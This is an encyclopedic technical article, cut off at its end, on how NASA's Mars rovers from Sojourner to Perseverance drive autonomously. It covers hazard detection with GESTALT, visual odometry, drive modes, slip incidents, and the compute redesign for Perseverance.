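# Autonomous driving on NASA's Mars rovers, from Spirit and Opportunity to Perseverance

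## Why Mars rovers drive partly by themselves

NASA has landed five wheeled rovers on Mars: Sojourner in 1997, the twins Spirit and Opportunity in 2004, Curiosity in 2012 and Perseverance in 2021. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA research centre in California, built all five and has operated them. Each carried software that could steer it around obstacles over part of its route without human supervision. Engineers at JPL choose where a rover should go, but how much of the driving they leave to the software has varied widely between rovers and often from day to day.

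### Delay and the daily plan

A radio signal takes 8 to 42 minutes to travel to Mars and back (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007, *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*). Perseverance has a top speed of 4.2 centimetres per second. If an operator steered it live at that speed, it would travel 20 to 106 metres between photographing a rock and receiving the command to stop. Live control works on the Moon, where the round trip takes under three seconds. Soviet operators drove the Lunokhod rovers more than 40 kilometres this way in the 1970s.

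NASA communicates with its Mars rovers through the Deep Space Network, a set of ground antennas shared with other spacecraft, and antenna time is scarce. This makes it impractical for operators to move a rover one metre, wait for a picture and then move it again. *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, by Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues, rules out remote control because of the network's scheduling limits, the signal delay and the need to cover hundreds of metres. JPL therefore normally sends a rover one set of commands per sol. A sol is a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes long, and missions count sols from landing. Some plans cover more than one sol. For example, Perseverance's team works five days a week, so its Friday plan usually spans three.

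JPL's rover planners, who write these commands, work from two kinds of image, both incomplete. Orbital maps of Perseverance's surroundings have a resolution of 30 to 60 centimetres per pixel, which is enough to route a drive around a crater or a field of dunes but too coarse to show a 20-centimetre rock. Planners for Spirit and Opportunity already treated rocks of that size as obstacles. In 2023 Perseverance drove 759 metres to cross Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field 520 metres wide. Much of the extra distance came from steering around rocks that did not appear in the orbital images, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023).

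The rover's own images show the ground much better, but only near where the last drive ended. On Spirit and Opportunity, distance measurements from the navigation cameras became sparse beyond about 15 metres, and those from the sharper panoramic cameras beyond about 50. The cameras were only a metre and a half above the ground, so a slight rise 50 metres away could hide several metres of terrain.

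The difference between orbital and ground-level images mattered again in December 2025, when JPL engineers had an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, plan the route for two Perseverance drives of 210 and 246 metres. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes them as the first AI-planned drives on another world. Claude worked from orbital images and slope data, and the engineers who reviewed the route made only minor changes. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes one change, in which the engineers divided the route more finely in a narrow corridor because ground-level images, which Claude had not received, showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly.

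### One drive day

A planning shift for Perseverance begins with the data from the previous drive. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto et al., 2023) describes the routine during 31 sols of long drives in the spring of 2022. An analyst checks whether a fault ended the drive early, whether the rover is stable with all six wheels on the ground, and whether the new images show a hazard near or under it. The analyst then declares driving "Go" or "No-Go". The campaign's only "No-Go" came after a software bug reset the computer mid-drive and erased some of its stored state.

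Rover planners build a three-dimensional model of the surroundings from the latest navigation camera images. For the first stretch, up to 30 metres, they usually pick the exact path, a method JPL calls directed driving. Past that point they switch on AutoNav, JPL's name for the onboard software that maps the terrain, detects hazards and steers around them. They give it waypoints no more than about 120 metres apart.

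AutoNav evaluates terrain only by its shape, so planners mark keep-out zones, which the rover may not enter, around hazards that shape doesn't reveal, such as potential sand traps. They also mark these zones around things they want to protect, such as sample tubes. They can also draw keep-in zones, which the rover must stay inside.

Temperature, sunlight and communication limit how long the rover can drive each sol. Its motors and cameras have to be warm, so driving generally can't start until late morning. It has to end before late afternoon, when the low Sun shines into the navigation cameras and spoils their images. The rover also generally has to stand still while it communicates with Earth or an orbiter. The team cancelled some midday communication sessions in 2022 to gain driving time, but could still never plan more than 4.25 hours of driving in one sol.

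Planners simulate the drive before sending commands to Mars. Each rover has two or three planners, who may simulate a complicated manoeuvre up to 20 times, according to Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet* (2021). Sometimes they also try it on a testbed rover, a full-scale engineering copy at JPL. Once the commands arrive, the rover drives until it reaches the last waypoint, runs out of time or trips a safety check. It then photographs the ground around its front and rear wheels and the terrain in the direction it will probably take next, and the planners start their next shift with those images.

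### Measuring the ground and the rover's own motion

Both the planners' terrain models and AutoNav's onboard maps depend on stereo vision. Two cameras side by side photograph the same scene, and software searches for the same small patch of ground in both images. A nearby patch appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, a distant one in almost the same position. The distance follows from triangulation:

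distance = (spacing of the cameras × focal length) ÷ shift between the images

with focal length and shift both in pixels. The navigation cameras on Spirit and Opportunity sat 20 centimetres apart and took images 1,024 pixels wide over a 45-degree view, which gives a focal length of roughly 1,240 pixels. A rock 5 metres away then shifts by about 49 pixels, and a rock 20 metres away by only 12. If the software mismatches the patches by one pixel, the resulting error is about 10 centimetres for the near rock and more than a metre and a half for the far one. Stereo vision also needs texture. Smooth sand offers little to match, and the map can end up with holes in it.

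A rover tracks its orientation with an inertial measurement unit. The unit has three accelerometers, which measure the rover's tilt from the pull of gravity, and three sensors that measure how fast it is turning. The software adds up the turns to track heading. On Spirit and Opportunity, the heading estimate drifted by less than 3 degrees per hour, and the rovers could correct it by locating the Sun with a camera. The unit supplied only orientation, so position had to come from another source.

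The simplest way to estimate a rover's position is wheel odometry, which calculates distance from how far the wheels have turned. One turn of Spirit's 25-centimetre wheels should carry the rover 79 centimetres. On firm, level plains, Spirit built up a position error of only 3% over 2 kilometres. On loose sand or a slope, a wheel can turn without moving the rover, but odometry still counts the distance. Engineers call the shortfall slip and express it as a percentage. A rover that advances 2 metres while its wheels turn far enough to cover 10 metres has 80% slip. Between sols 188 and 191, Opportunity drove 17.5 metres up, across and down slopes of 15 to 19 degrees. By the end, wheel odometry put it 5 metres from its true position.

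Planners cannot reliably predict slip from pictures. On sol 399 Spirit stopped making progress on a 16-degree slope, yet a few metres further on it climbed a 19-degree slope with only 20% slip. Biesiadecki and colleagues could find no visible difference between the two surfaces. A rover can instead detect slip as it drives by using visual odometry, which measures its actual motion by tracking terrain features between stereo images.

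### Four levels of authority

Planners choose a drive mode for each part of a route. Perseverance has four modes, which differ in whether the onboard software may assess the terrain ahead and whether it may change the path.

| Mode | Judges terrain ahead? | May change the path? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNGUARDED | No | No | Follows the path from Earth regardless of any onboard map |
| GUARDED | Yes | No | Stops before a detected hazard |
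| AVOID_KOZ | No | Yes | Steers around keep-out zones only |
| AVOID_ALL | Yes | Yes | Steers around detected hazards and keep-out zones |

*Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues) and *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) define the drive modes. AVOID_ALL is the standard autonomous mode and accounts for most of the distance. No planner had used AVOID_KOZ on Mars by December 2025. In an UNGUARDED drive, "unguarded" means only that the rover does not look ahead. It can still run visual odometry.

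GUARDED driving, in which planners fixed the direction but the software could stop the rover, was useful at the end of a drive. If scientists wanted to use the robotic arm the next sol, engineers needed a picture of the ground that would lie beneath it, and no camera on Spirit or Opportunity could see under the rover. The rover therefore had to photograph that ground first and then roll forward between half a metre and 3 metres onto it, in a fixed direction. Planners could not inspect the spot beforehand because they did not know where AutoNav would finish, so they relied on the software to stop the rover if necessary. On sol 147, it stopped Spirit from driving into a rock.

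### Checks before and during a move

Such a veto is a predictive check, in which the software tests a planned motion against its terrain map before the wheels turn. Reactive checks use measurements taken during the drive. Eight times a second, Spirit and Opportunity compared tilt, suspension angles and motor currents with preset limits, and halted if a value stayed out of range. These checks also protected the rovers during directed drives, when no software examined the ground ahead. However, they respond late, since a tilt limit trips only when the rover is already tilting.

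Predictive checks use stereo vision to measure the shape of the terrain, so they can detect rocks, ditches and steep slopes but not flat patches of soft sand, where the wheels can slip. The rover has to detect slip as it happens, by comparing its motion, as measured by visual odometry, with how much its wheels have turned.

Two Opportunity drives, described by Maimone (2009) in *Planetary Rover Systems*, show the value of comparing a rover's actual progress with the distance commanded. On sol 446, 50 metres of directed driving moved the rover only 2 metres and buried its wheels, and the team needed five weeks to recover. On sol 603, visual odometry registered 44% slip and the rover stopped after covering 4 of the 5 commanded metres. That recovery took a day. The team could have accepted more than thirty needless one-day stops before losing as much time as it lost to the one burial. This calculation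 leaves out the risk of losing a rover permanently. Spirit drove into another sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

"There is no kill switch," Maimone notes, so the software has to be conservative by itself. JPL calls any unplanned interruption of a drive command a fault, and many faults are harmless. AutoNav drives are expected to end in a time-limit fault, which means the rover used all the time it had. A fault for finding no safe path usually means that the software kept the rover from driving over an obstacle.

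A rover that stops itself for safety can lose most of a day's drive. On sol 385, the last sol of a weekend plan, Perseverance had to pass between two crater rims that planners had covered with keep-out zones. It had driven about 470 metres since the start of the plan, and its position had become so uncertain that the software could no longer guarantee a path clear of both zones. The rover stopped after 14 metres that sol, during a campaign in which 200-metre drives were routine. The planners had expected this but sent the plan anyway, because they were willing to accept a short drive for the chance of a longer one.

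### Sojourner, 1997

Sojourner, the first Mars rover, already had most of these arrangements in simple form. It weighed 11.5 kilograms and moved at no more than 0.7 centimetres per second. It stayed close to its lander, whose stereo cameras photographed it at the end of each sol so that an operator could correct its estimated position. *Sojourner on Mars and Lessons Learned for Future Planetary Rovers* (Wilcox and Nguyen, 1997) describes two main ways of driving it. "Move" sent it a set distance with no hazard avoidance, while "Go to Waypoint" let it find its own way to a target within a time limit.

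In waypoint mode, the rover drove a short distance, stopped and scanned the ground. JPL now gives the distance between stops as 13 centimetres, but Wilcox and Nguyen give it as one wheel radius, with a new height map every 6.5 centimetres. Five lasers projected stripes in front of the rover, and a camera recorded where they fell. If a stripe was out of its expected place, the ground was higher or lower than a flat surface. Each scan yielded at most 20 points, whereas Opportunity's navigation cameras later averaged 48,000 per image pair.

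In *On-Board Software for the Mars Pathfinder Microrover*, Morrison and Nguyen list three features of that sparse map that counted as hazards: a missing point close to the rover, which might be a drop-off; a large height difference between neighbouring points, which suggested a rock or a hole; and a large difference between the highest and lowest points, which indicated a steep slope. The rover turned on the spot until it found a clear gap, drove past the obstacle and curved back towards its goal. If it bumped into something or a sensor reading left the safe range, it gave up the traverse, unless the operator had already allowed it to back up and try again.

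Sojourner lasted 83 sols and drove about 100 metres. For the first 12 sols, its operators relied mostly on simple commands such as "Move" because the ground near the lander was almost free of obstacles. Waypoint driving worked among rocks and drop-offs on sols 24 and 33. Biesiadecki and colleagues write that the team still greatly underused the rover's autonomy, partly because the team was generally cautious in its operations.

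## Spirit and Opportunity: hazard avoidance and visual odometry, 2004 to 2018

Spirit and Opportunity landed on opposite sides of Mars in January 2004, Spirit in Gusev Crater and Opportunity on the plain of Meridiani. NASA designed them to last 90 sols and drive at least 600 metres. In autonomous mode they had to average 35 metres per hour on moderately rocky ground. On drives of up to 100 metres, the error in their estimated position had to stay within 10% of the distance covered. Each rover ran all its software on a single 20 MHz processor, with 200 times the clock rate of Sojourner's but shared among dozens of tasks.

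Two programs gave the rovers some autonomy. GESTALT detected hazards and chose paths, and visual odometry measured how far the rover had actually moved. Both were slow, so planners had to decide each sol whether the extra safety was worth driving a shorter distance.

### How GESTALT chose a path

GESTALT stands for Grid-based Estimation of Surface Traversability Applied to Local Terrain. Its designers took the idea from Morphin, an algorithm developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Biesiadecki and colleagues describe its cycle, as do Maimone, Johnson and colleagues (2004), in *Autonomous Navigation Results from the Mars Exploration Rover (MER) Mission*:

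1. The rover takes a pair of stereo images, shrinks them to 256 by 256 pixels and calculates the positions of points on the ground. This takes 24 to 30 seconds. An average pair from Spirit's hazard cameras gave 15,000 points.
2. The software sorts the points into a map of 20-centimetre squares. The map covers 10 by 10 metres on Spirit and 12 by 12 on Opportunity.
3. For each square, the software fits a flat plane to the points inside a surrounding disk 2.6 metres across. It measures the slope of the plane, the roughness (how far the points scatter around the plane) and the largest step in height. Typical limits are 20 degrees, 7 centimetres and 20 centimetres.
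4. It converts each measurement into a score and gives the square the lowest of the three. A level patch with a tall rock on it therefore still fails. Where new images overlap old ones, the new scores replace the old.
5. It lays dozens of candidate paths over the map, mostly arcs of different curvature, and adds up the scores of the squares that each path crosses. Nearby squares count for more.
6. It adjusts the totals to favour paths that lead towards the goal and need little change of steering. The rover drives along the winning path, usually for between 35 centimetres and a metre, and starts again.

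If no path scores well enough, the rover photographs the ground in the opposite direction and looks for a path there. If it finds none, the drive ends.

One cycle took about 70 seconds of computing. While moving, the rover usually travelled at 3.75 centimetres per second and covered half a metre in 13 seconds, so it spent most of an autonomous drive standing still. Its median speed in the first months, including computing time, was 0.6 centimetres per second, or about 22 metres per hour.

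### The rover as a disk

GESTALT modeled the rover as a disk just wide enough to enclose the solar panels, the rover's widest part. A disk covers the same ground whichever way the rover faces, so GESTALT needed only one score per square and could evaluate a path by simple addition. The real rover has six wheels on a jointed suspension, and its heading determines which wheel meets which rock. An exact check would have had to work out how the wheels and body sat on the ground at every point of every candidate path. Maimone and colleagues call the disk a "gross simplification" and say they used it for computational efficiency.

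The simplification made the software cautious. At first, GESTALT rejected a square if it found a 20-centimetre height difference anywhere in the disk, even where no wheel would go. Several times this kept Spirit from crossing low mounds shaped roughly like a baseball pitcher's mound. An update in April 2004 corrected this and also let the software skip a terrain analysis when earlier images showed that every path was safe. Even so, planners could often direct a rover safely through places that GESTALT rejected. This drawback mattered more for later rovers in rockier terrain.

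Engineers had tested GESTALT almost entirely with the hazard cameras, wide-angle pairs fixed to the rover's body. At Opportunity's landing site in Meridiani, the soil was so fine that these cameras recorded too little texture for stereo matching, and the team had to switch to the navigation cameras on the mast. Their narrower view covered only about one path's width a few metres ahead. Opportunity could check its intended path and stop for a hazard, but it had little information for steering around one. This was usually enough because the plain had almost no rocks.

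### How visual odometry works

GESTALT relied on wheel odometry to keep track of obstacles that had left the cameras' view, but wheel slip could make the odometry inaccurate. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies explain in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* how the rovers used images to correct it.

The software starts with a stereo pair from the navigation cameras and searches one image for corners, small spots where the brightness changes sharply in more than one direction. Corners are easy to find again in another image. The software divides the image into a grid, keeps the strongest corner in each cell and enforces a minimum spacing, so that the corners are spread across the scene. It then finds each corner in the other image and traces a ray from each camera towards it. The two rays should meet at the corner's position in space, but in practice they miss slightly, and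 the software discards any corner for which the gap is large.

The rover then drives up to about 75 centimetres and takes a second stereo pair, which must overlap the first by at least 60%. The software uses wheel odometry to predict roughly where each feature should appear, searches near that spot, and calculates the feature's new position. The ground is rigid, so the distances between features should not have changed, and the software discards features whose distances from the others have.

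RANSAC (random sample consensus) removes the false matches that remain. It picks a small set of features at random, typically six, and calculates the motion that best fits them. It then counts how many of all the features appear within about half a pixel of where that motion would put them. After a fixed number of trials, it keeps the motion with the highest count. A motion calculated from a sample that contains a false match usually fits few other features, so its count is low. The final calculation uses only the features that fit the chosen motion.

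That calculation uses one equation for each feature:

P_C = R·P_P + T + e

P_P is the feature's measured position before the move and P_C its measured position afterwards, each with three coordinates. R is a rotation and T a shift in position, and together they describe the rover's motion. The last term, e, is the error that remains because neither measurement is perfect. Each feature has its own P_P, P_C and e, but all of them share the same R and T, since the ground stayed still and only the rover moved. The software searches for the R and T that minimise

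the sum over all features of eᵀ·W·e

where W is a matrix that expresses how much to trust the measurements of that feature. It is the inverse of their combined uncertainty.

W matters because stereo cameras measure a feature's direction much better than its distance. The uncertainty around a feature is a long ellipsoid pointing away from the cameras, and with W the formula penalizes an error across the ellipsoid much more than an error along it. The quick fits inside RANSAC give each feature only a single weight, so they treat errors in every direction alike. The fit with W produces a maximum-likelihood estimate, the motion under which the actual measurements would have been most probable. Because W depends on R, the software starts from an approximate answer and refines it until the rotation practically stops changing.

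If the software found too few features or could not converge on a solution, it kept the wheel odometry estimate. Planners had to allow for this in every drive they wrote.

### Tests on Earth and results on Mars

In an indoor sandbox at JPL, engineers drove a testbed rover 2.45 metres over six rocks in 35-centimetre steps. For the last step, they held the rover in place while its wheels turned. Slip reached 85% during the run. Wheel odometry error exceeded the 10% design limit after 1.4 metres, while visual odometry error stayed below 1% of the distance.

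This test made the system look better than it was. The engineers later found that much of their indoor success came from features on the walls of the room, which barely changed size as the rover moved. The test also used the wide-angle hazard cameras, whereas the rovers on Mars used only the navigation cameras for visual odometry. Outdoor trials with Rocky 8, a JPL research rover, are more convincing, although they used larger images than Spirit and Opportunity could process. Visual odometry was off by less than 2.5% over a 24-metre course at JPL, and by less than 1.5% over 29 metres in the Californian desert, at a site with slopes of loose sand.

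By March 2005, about 14 months into the mission, the visual odometry software had reached a solution in 590 of 609 attempts on Spirit (97%) and 828 of 875 on Opportunity (95%). Most failures occurred when the rover had turned too far between pictures or the ground had too little texture. The drives included tilts of up to 31 degrees. On sol 206, Spirit tried to climb a slope of more than 25 degrees, and visual odometry measured 125% slip, meaning that the rover had slid backwards by a quarter of the distance its wheels should have carried it forwards.

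Visual odometry could still produce a wrong solution. On sols 137 and 141, Opportunity's software calculated several impossible movements because engineers had set the minimum spacing between features too low, which let the features bunch together in one small area. Raising the minimum solved the problem. On sol 235, the cameras pointed at two small rocks, but the most prominent object in the picture was the rover's shadow. The software tracked the shadow, which moved with the rover, and produced a false estimate. After that, planners accounted for the shadow when aiming the cameras. From February 2005, they could also limit how large a movement the software would accept.

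### From extra credit to safety system

The mission's original design did not include visual odometry. Engineers added it as an "extra credit" item. It went through formal software testing, but the operations team never practised with it in readiness tests before the mission. Planners left it off at first, partly because they did not know it well and partly because it was slow. One update took nearly three minutes on average, which limited a rover to about 10 metres per hour.

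The planners used visual odometry more on steep ground. Opportunity's planners had tables that predicted slip on pure sand, but none for bedrock or mixtures of rock and sand, so they began using visual odometry on those surfaces inside Eagle Crater, where the rover had landed. In the larger Endurance Crater, from sol 133 to sol 312, they ran it almost continuously. On sol 304, Opportunity drove more than 8 metres across a slope of 20 to 24 degrees and stopped with its target within reach of the arm. Early in the mission, the team had sometimes needed several days to reach targets a few metres away. Spirit's planners first used visual odometry nearly six months after landing, when the rover reached the Columbia Hills.

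Visual odometry also protected the rovers. Between sols 249 and 265, Opportunity repeatedly slid towards Wopmay, a rock 1.5 metres long at the foot of a sandy slope. Planners had allowed for slip in their commands, and the rover cut several drives short when visual odometry showed that it was too close to the rock.

Visual odometry was next used for slip checks, in which the rover measures its motion only occasionally, to find out whether it is still moving forward. Spirit's planners devised the check after sol 339, in December 2004, when a potato-sized rock jammed in a rear wheel and delayed the team by a week. They could, for example, have the rover stop if it was slipping by more than half. An early limit of 40% stopped Spirit too often, so planners raised it until the rover stopped only when it was making almost no progress. On sol 454, Spirit stopped after measuring more than 90% slip.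 Pictures showed two rocks close to falling into the wheels, and the team turned back to look for another route.

The slip check already existed when Opportunity got stuck in a sand ripple, later named Purgatory, on sol 446 in April 2005, but the incident made the check routine on sand. In the preceding four months, Opportunity had made some of its longest drives and had rarely used visual odometry. It had crossed many ripples without trouble before Purgatory.

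Visual odometry helped the team get Opportunity out of the sand. The sand had too few natural features to track, but the software could use the rover's wheel tracks instead. From sol 463 to sol 483, slip stayed between 98.9% and 99.5%, and on many sols the rover moved about a millimetre for every 2 metres commanded. The team had programmed it to stop if it made real progress or if visual odometry failed, since failure might mean that the rover had moved too far for the software to match the pictures. It stopped on sol 484, free of the sand.

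The escape also allowed a rare test of accuracy on Mars. Maimone and colleagues compared the onboard measurements with sharper pictures processed on Earth and found an average error of about 2 millimetres or less per update. During the comparison the rover never moved more than 7 centimetres in a day, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy on normal drives.

After Purgatory, planners limited directed driving on sand to a few metres at a time, initially 5, with a slip check over the next 20 centimetres. Directed driving covered 5 metres in under three minutes and the check added a few more, while continuous visual odometry would have taken about half an hour over the same distance. The limit reduced how far the wheels could dig before the rover stopped, although a rover could still get stuck.

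*The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software* (Biesiadecki and Maimone, 2006) distinguishes faults that leave the rover safe from faults that suggest danger. Too many failed visual odometry updates or a failure to find a safe path counted as a "goal error", meaning the rover was safe but had not reached its target. Excessive tilt or a motor problem counted as a "motion error", which normally blocked all further driving until engineers on Earth had examined the data.

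### Choosing how to drive

Directed driving reached 124 metres per hour. AutoNav reached 36 metres per hour on safe ground and 10 among obstacles, and adding visual odometry reduced the speed to 6. Limits on energy and temperature typically left only one and a half to two hours for driving. Biesiadecki and colleagues estimate that a 70-metre drive would take 25 minutes for the first 50 metres, using directed driving, and an hour for the last 20, using AutoNav. Using AutoNav for the whole drive would take 2 to 7 hours, or up to 12 with visual odometry.

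Planners therefore used directed driving as far as they could judge the ground, then AutoNav for the remaining time. The directed part could reach 70 metres at Gusev. Before the Purgatory entrapment, it sometimes exceeded 100 metres on the smoother plain at Meridiani.

Opportunity's planners also used AutoNav as a fallback. Their main worry was small hollows they could not see in the pictures. From April 2004, the rover could stop when its suspension bent more than expected, back up several metres and continue with AutoNav, which could detect hollows ahead. Later drives began with 30 to 60 metres under loose suspension limits, switched to stricter limits where the pictures were less reliable, and ended with AutoNav.

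In the Columbia Hills, slip and closely spaced rocks often limited directed driving to between 3 and 10 metres. Planners relied on visual odometry and manually marked keep-out zones around the rocks, because also running AutoNav would have roughly doubled the driving time.

Directed driving required more work on Earth. In the first months, planners needed up to 10 hours to prepare a drive of 20 to 40 metres at Gusev. With practice, they could prepare a drive of more than 100 metres in 2 to 4 hours. But they could not plan a directed drive over ground that no camera had photographed, so on sol 109 Spirit needed AutoNav to continue beyond a horizon 50 metres away. Its tracks showed that it had steered around large rocks on slopes of up to 9 degrees.

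GESTALT considered only the few metres around the rover, so it could steer into a dead end. In mid-2006 JPL uploaded Field D*, a path planner that works on a larger map. Field D* estimates how difficult it would be to reach the goal from different places on the map, and revises those estimates when the rover finds a new obstacle, without restarting the calculation. It also interpolates between grid points, so its paths can cross the grid at any angle. A rover using Field D* could back out of a dead end and try another way. Even with Field D*, GESTALT could not recognise soft sand.

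### How much of the driving was autonomous?

Maimone and colleagues list the distance covered in each mode up to 15 August 2005:

| Mode | Spirit | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Directed driving | 451 m (9%) | 1,973 m (33%) |
| Driving to a waypoint without checking terrain | 2,196 m (46%) | 1,911 m (32%) |
| Visual odometry without checking terrain | 789 m (16%) | 682 m (11%) |
| AutoNav | 1,318 m (27%) | 1,262 m (21%) |

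Guarded driving accounted for most of the rest. The distances come from the rovers' own estimates, which can be too high where the wheels slipped.

The share of driving that counts as autonomous depends heavily on the definition. In waypoint driving, the software chose the arcs and corrected the heading but did not look for hazards. Counting every mode except directed driving as at least partly autonomous gives a share of 91% for Spirit and 67% for Opportunity, while counting only AutoNav gives 24% for the two rovers together.

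The share of Spirit's driving that was autonomous also depends on the date. By mid-June 2004, Spirit had driven 1,253 metres autonomously, or 37% of its distance, according to Maimone and colleagues. Its AutoNav total had barely grown by August 2005, after more than a year in the hills.

collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) puts AutoNav's share for Spirit and Opportunity at only about 5%, without explaining the calculation. The likeliest reason for the gap is that the article uses the distance from the whole of both missions. Opportunity drove 45.16 kilometres in its lifetime and Spirit 7.7, and the 2,580 metres of AutoNav in the table make up 4.9% of that total. The 5% figure would be right if planners hardly used AutoNav after August 2005. It could also come from dividing the early AutoNav distance by the final odometer readings,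 in which case it would leave out any later autonomous driving.

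## Curiosity's limits and the redesign for Perseverance, 2012 to 2020

Curiosity landed in Gale Crater in August 2012. It used the same GESTALT hazard-avoidance software as Spirit, and its 133 MHz processor had nearly seven times the clock rate. Yet it completed only about 6.2% of its travels autonomously, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). AutoNav had accounted for about a quarter of Spirit and Opportunity's early driving.

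The 6.2% almost certainly covers only drives where the software could steer around hazards. Rankin, Maimone and colleagues found in *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years* that Curiosity used some form of visual odometry on more than 88% of its route. Its planners relied on the software to measure the rover's motion but seldom let it choose the path.

### Why Curiosity rarely steered itself

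One reason was speed. McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2020), in *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation*, give Curiosity's average speeds when driving to a waypoint. The last column follows from them:

| Onboard image processing | Average speed | Time for 100 metres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 103 m/h | 58 minutes |
| Visual odometry | 46 m/h | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Hazard avoidance | 15.7 m/h | 6 hours 22 minutes |
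| Both | 11.3 m/h | 8 hours 51 minutes |

Visual odometry was much faster on Curiosity than on Spirit and Opportunity. An update took 47 seconds on average instead of nearly three minutes, and the software reached a solution in 20,588 of 20,682 attempts. Hazard avoidance remained slow because Curiosity's navigation cameras covered only 45 degrees. At every stop, the mast had to turn them to take image pairs in three directions, and the front hazard cameras took a fourth pair. The processor, which spent about half its time on unrelated routine tasks, then had to process all four pairs before the rover could move another 50 to 100 centimetres.

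Most of Curiosity's drives were also too short to need AutoNav. They averaged 28.9 metres over the first seven years, and planners could check that much ground in the previous sol's images. Drives were often short because scientists wanted to use the robotic arm on a nearby rock. AutoNav was most useful for extending a drive past the ground planners could see. On sol 665, Curiosity made its longest drive of those years, 142.5 metres, and AutoNav handled the last 25 metres.

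On sol 490, after Curiosity had driven 4.6 of a planned 20 kilometres, the team found wheel damage serious enough to threaten the mission. Small, sharp rocks fixed in the ground had punctured and torn the wheels' thin aluminium. Curiosity's software turned the wheels at constant speeds whatever the terrain, so when one wheel met such a rock, the others kept pushing it forward. GESTALT offered little protection, because a small pointed rock could pass all of its terrain tests.

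Planners became warier of letting the rover navigate by itself over ground they had not inspected. They sometimes chose guarded driving instead of AutoNav to cross a small unseen patch. They also made AutoNav stricter, with much the same 20-centimetre rule that engineers had dropped on Spirit in 2004 for being too cautious. On sol 677 Curiosity reached a low ridge and switched to AutoNav, which classified the ridge as impassable and turned the rover sharply left. After half a metre the software found the rover too close to the ridge to continue, and the drive ended 36.8 metres short of its goal.

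Planners also tried driving backwards, because tests on Earth had shown that this put less force on the wheels. It did not slow the damage. The rover had to turn around before and after such drives, and a full turn on the spot added up to 10 metres of travel for a wheel.

A software patch was more successful. From sol 1678, in April 2017, Curiosity adjusted the speed of each wheel eight times a second, using the rover's measured tilt and suspension angles. When one wheel climbed a rock, the others slowed down instead of forcing it forward. Drives took about 10% longer. Tests without the patch had predicted four broken treads on a single wheel within 5 kilometres of the first break, but Curiosity's worst wheel had two after that distance. Rankin and colleagues caution that gentler terrain may explain part of the difference. The team had also learned to recognise the most damaging terrain from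 orbit and route the rover around it.

Sand gave planners another reason to accept slow driving. On sol 672, Curiosity started to sink while running only occasional slip checks. The software detected that the motors were drawing more current than expected, ran an extra check and stopped the rover. The team needed only one sol to free it. About 40 sols later, in the sandy Hidden Valley, Curiosity covered less than half the commanded distance on one drive. Planners have since preferred to run visual odometry at every step.

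Curiosity regained some of the lost speed more than a decade after landing, when it received its first major software update in seven years. One of the update's roughly 180 changes let the rover cover ground more quickly, according to Digital Trends' *NASA's Curiosity Mars rover gets a speed boost*.

### What Perseverance had to do

Perseverance's mission required much more driving. To set its requirements, engineers wrote a reference scenario in which the rover would visit two geological areas, each a kilometre wide, and drive 12 kilometres in 85 sols. That is an average of 141 metres per sol, about the same as Curiosity's longest drive in a single sol. Curiosity had taken 1,187 sols to cover the same distance. Its median drive was about 28 metres, and it drove more than 100 metres on only 18 of its first 2,500 sols.

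The comparison is not entirely fair, since Curiosity's scientists often did not want to drive far. Even so, the rover was too slow for the new scenario. At 15.7 metres per hour, it would need nine hours to cover 141 metres, far more than a rover has for driving in one sol.

The terrain would be harder too. Planetary scientists measure rockiness by cumulative fractional area (CFA), the share of the ground that rocks cover. Curiosity had mostly driven where CFA was 7% or less. Several candidate landing sites for Perseverance had continuous areas with a CFA of 10 to 15%, and parts of Jezero Crater, the eventual choice, reached 15 to 20%.

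GESTALT could not handle that many rocks because it treated the rover as a disk whose centre had to stay at least one radius away from every obstacle. For example, if the disk has a radius of 1.5 metres, a rock 40 centimetres across closes off a circle 3.4 metres wide, with about 70 times the area of the rock. The rover can go around these circles when rocks are sparse, but when rocks are dense, the circles merge and close gaps that the real rover could use.

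The disk also wastes space. A rover is longer than it is wide, so the disk requires a gap as wide as the rover is long, even when the rover is driving straight through. It also rules out driving with a rock between the wheels. McHenry and colleagues found that the disk model hampered navigation above 7% CFA and left almost no chance of finding a 100-metre path at 15%.

### A second computer for images

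Perseverance has the same type of main processor as Curiosity, so JPL added a second computer, the Vision Compute Element, to gain speed. This computer first helped guide the spacecraft to a safe landing spot, then took over image processing for driving. It contains another processor of the same type and a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. The chip matches patches of ground between the left and right images and compares features between successive image pairs for visual odometry.

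The new computer processes a pair of 1,280-by-960-pixel images in a few seconds. The main computer would need about a minute, according to JPL's *Mobility*. Perseverance's navigation cameras also cover more than 90 degrees, so one pair of images replaces Curiosity's four pairs and the mast does not have to turn. That one pair still gives about five times as many distance measurements.

JPL kept the change small by still routing camera images through the main computer, which passes them to the second one. Connecting the cameras directly to the second computer would have meant redesigning inherited electronics. If the second computer failed, the main one could take over its work, but the rover would drive more slowly. Engineers also considered moving parts of GESTALT onto the chip, but image processing already filled nearly all of it, and moving more code there would have added cost and schedule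 risk.

Fast visual odometry also made a better map possible. Spirit and Opportunity usually drove without visual odometry, so their estimated position could shift between pictures. If GESTALT had combined height measurements from different stops, such a shift could have looked like a step in the ground. GESTALT instead scored each set of measurements separately and combined only the scores. Perseverance can run visual odometry all the time, which lets its software merge the heights into one continuously updated map.

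### Planning while the wheels turn

The second remedy was to use the rover's driving time. Curiosity took pictures, processed them and chose a path before driving. Perseverance does most of this work during the drive. It usually moves in one-metre steps, each taking about 24 seconds at full speed.

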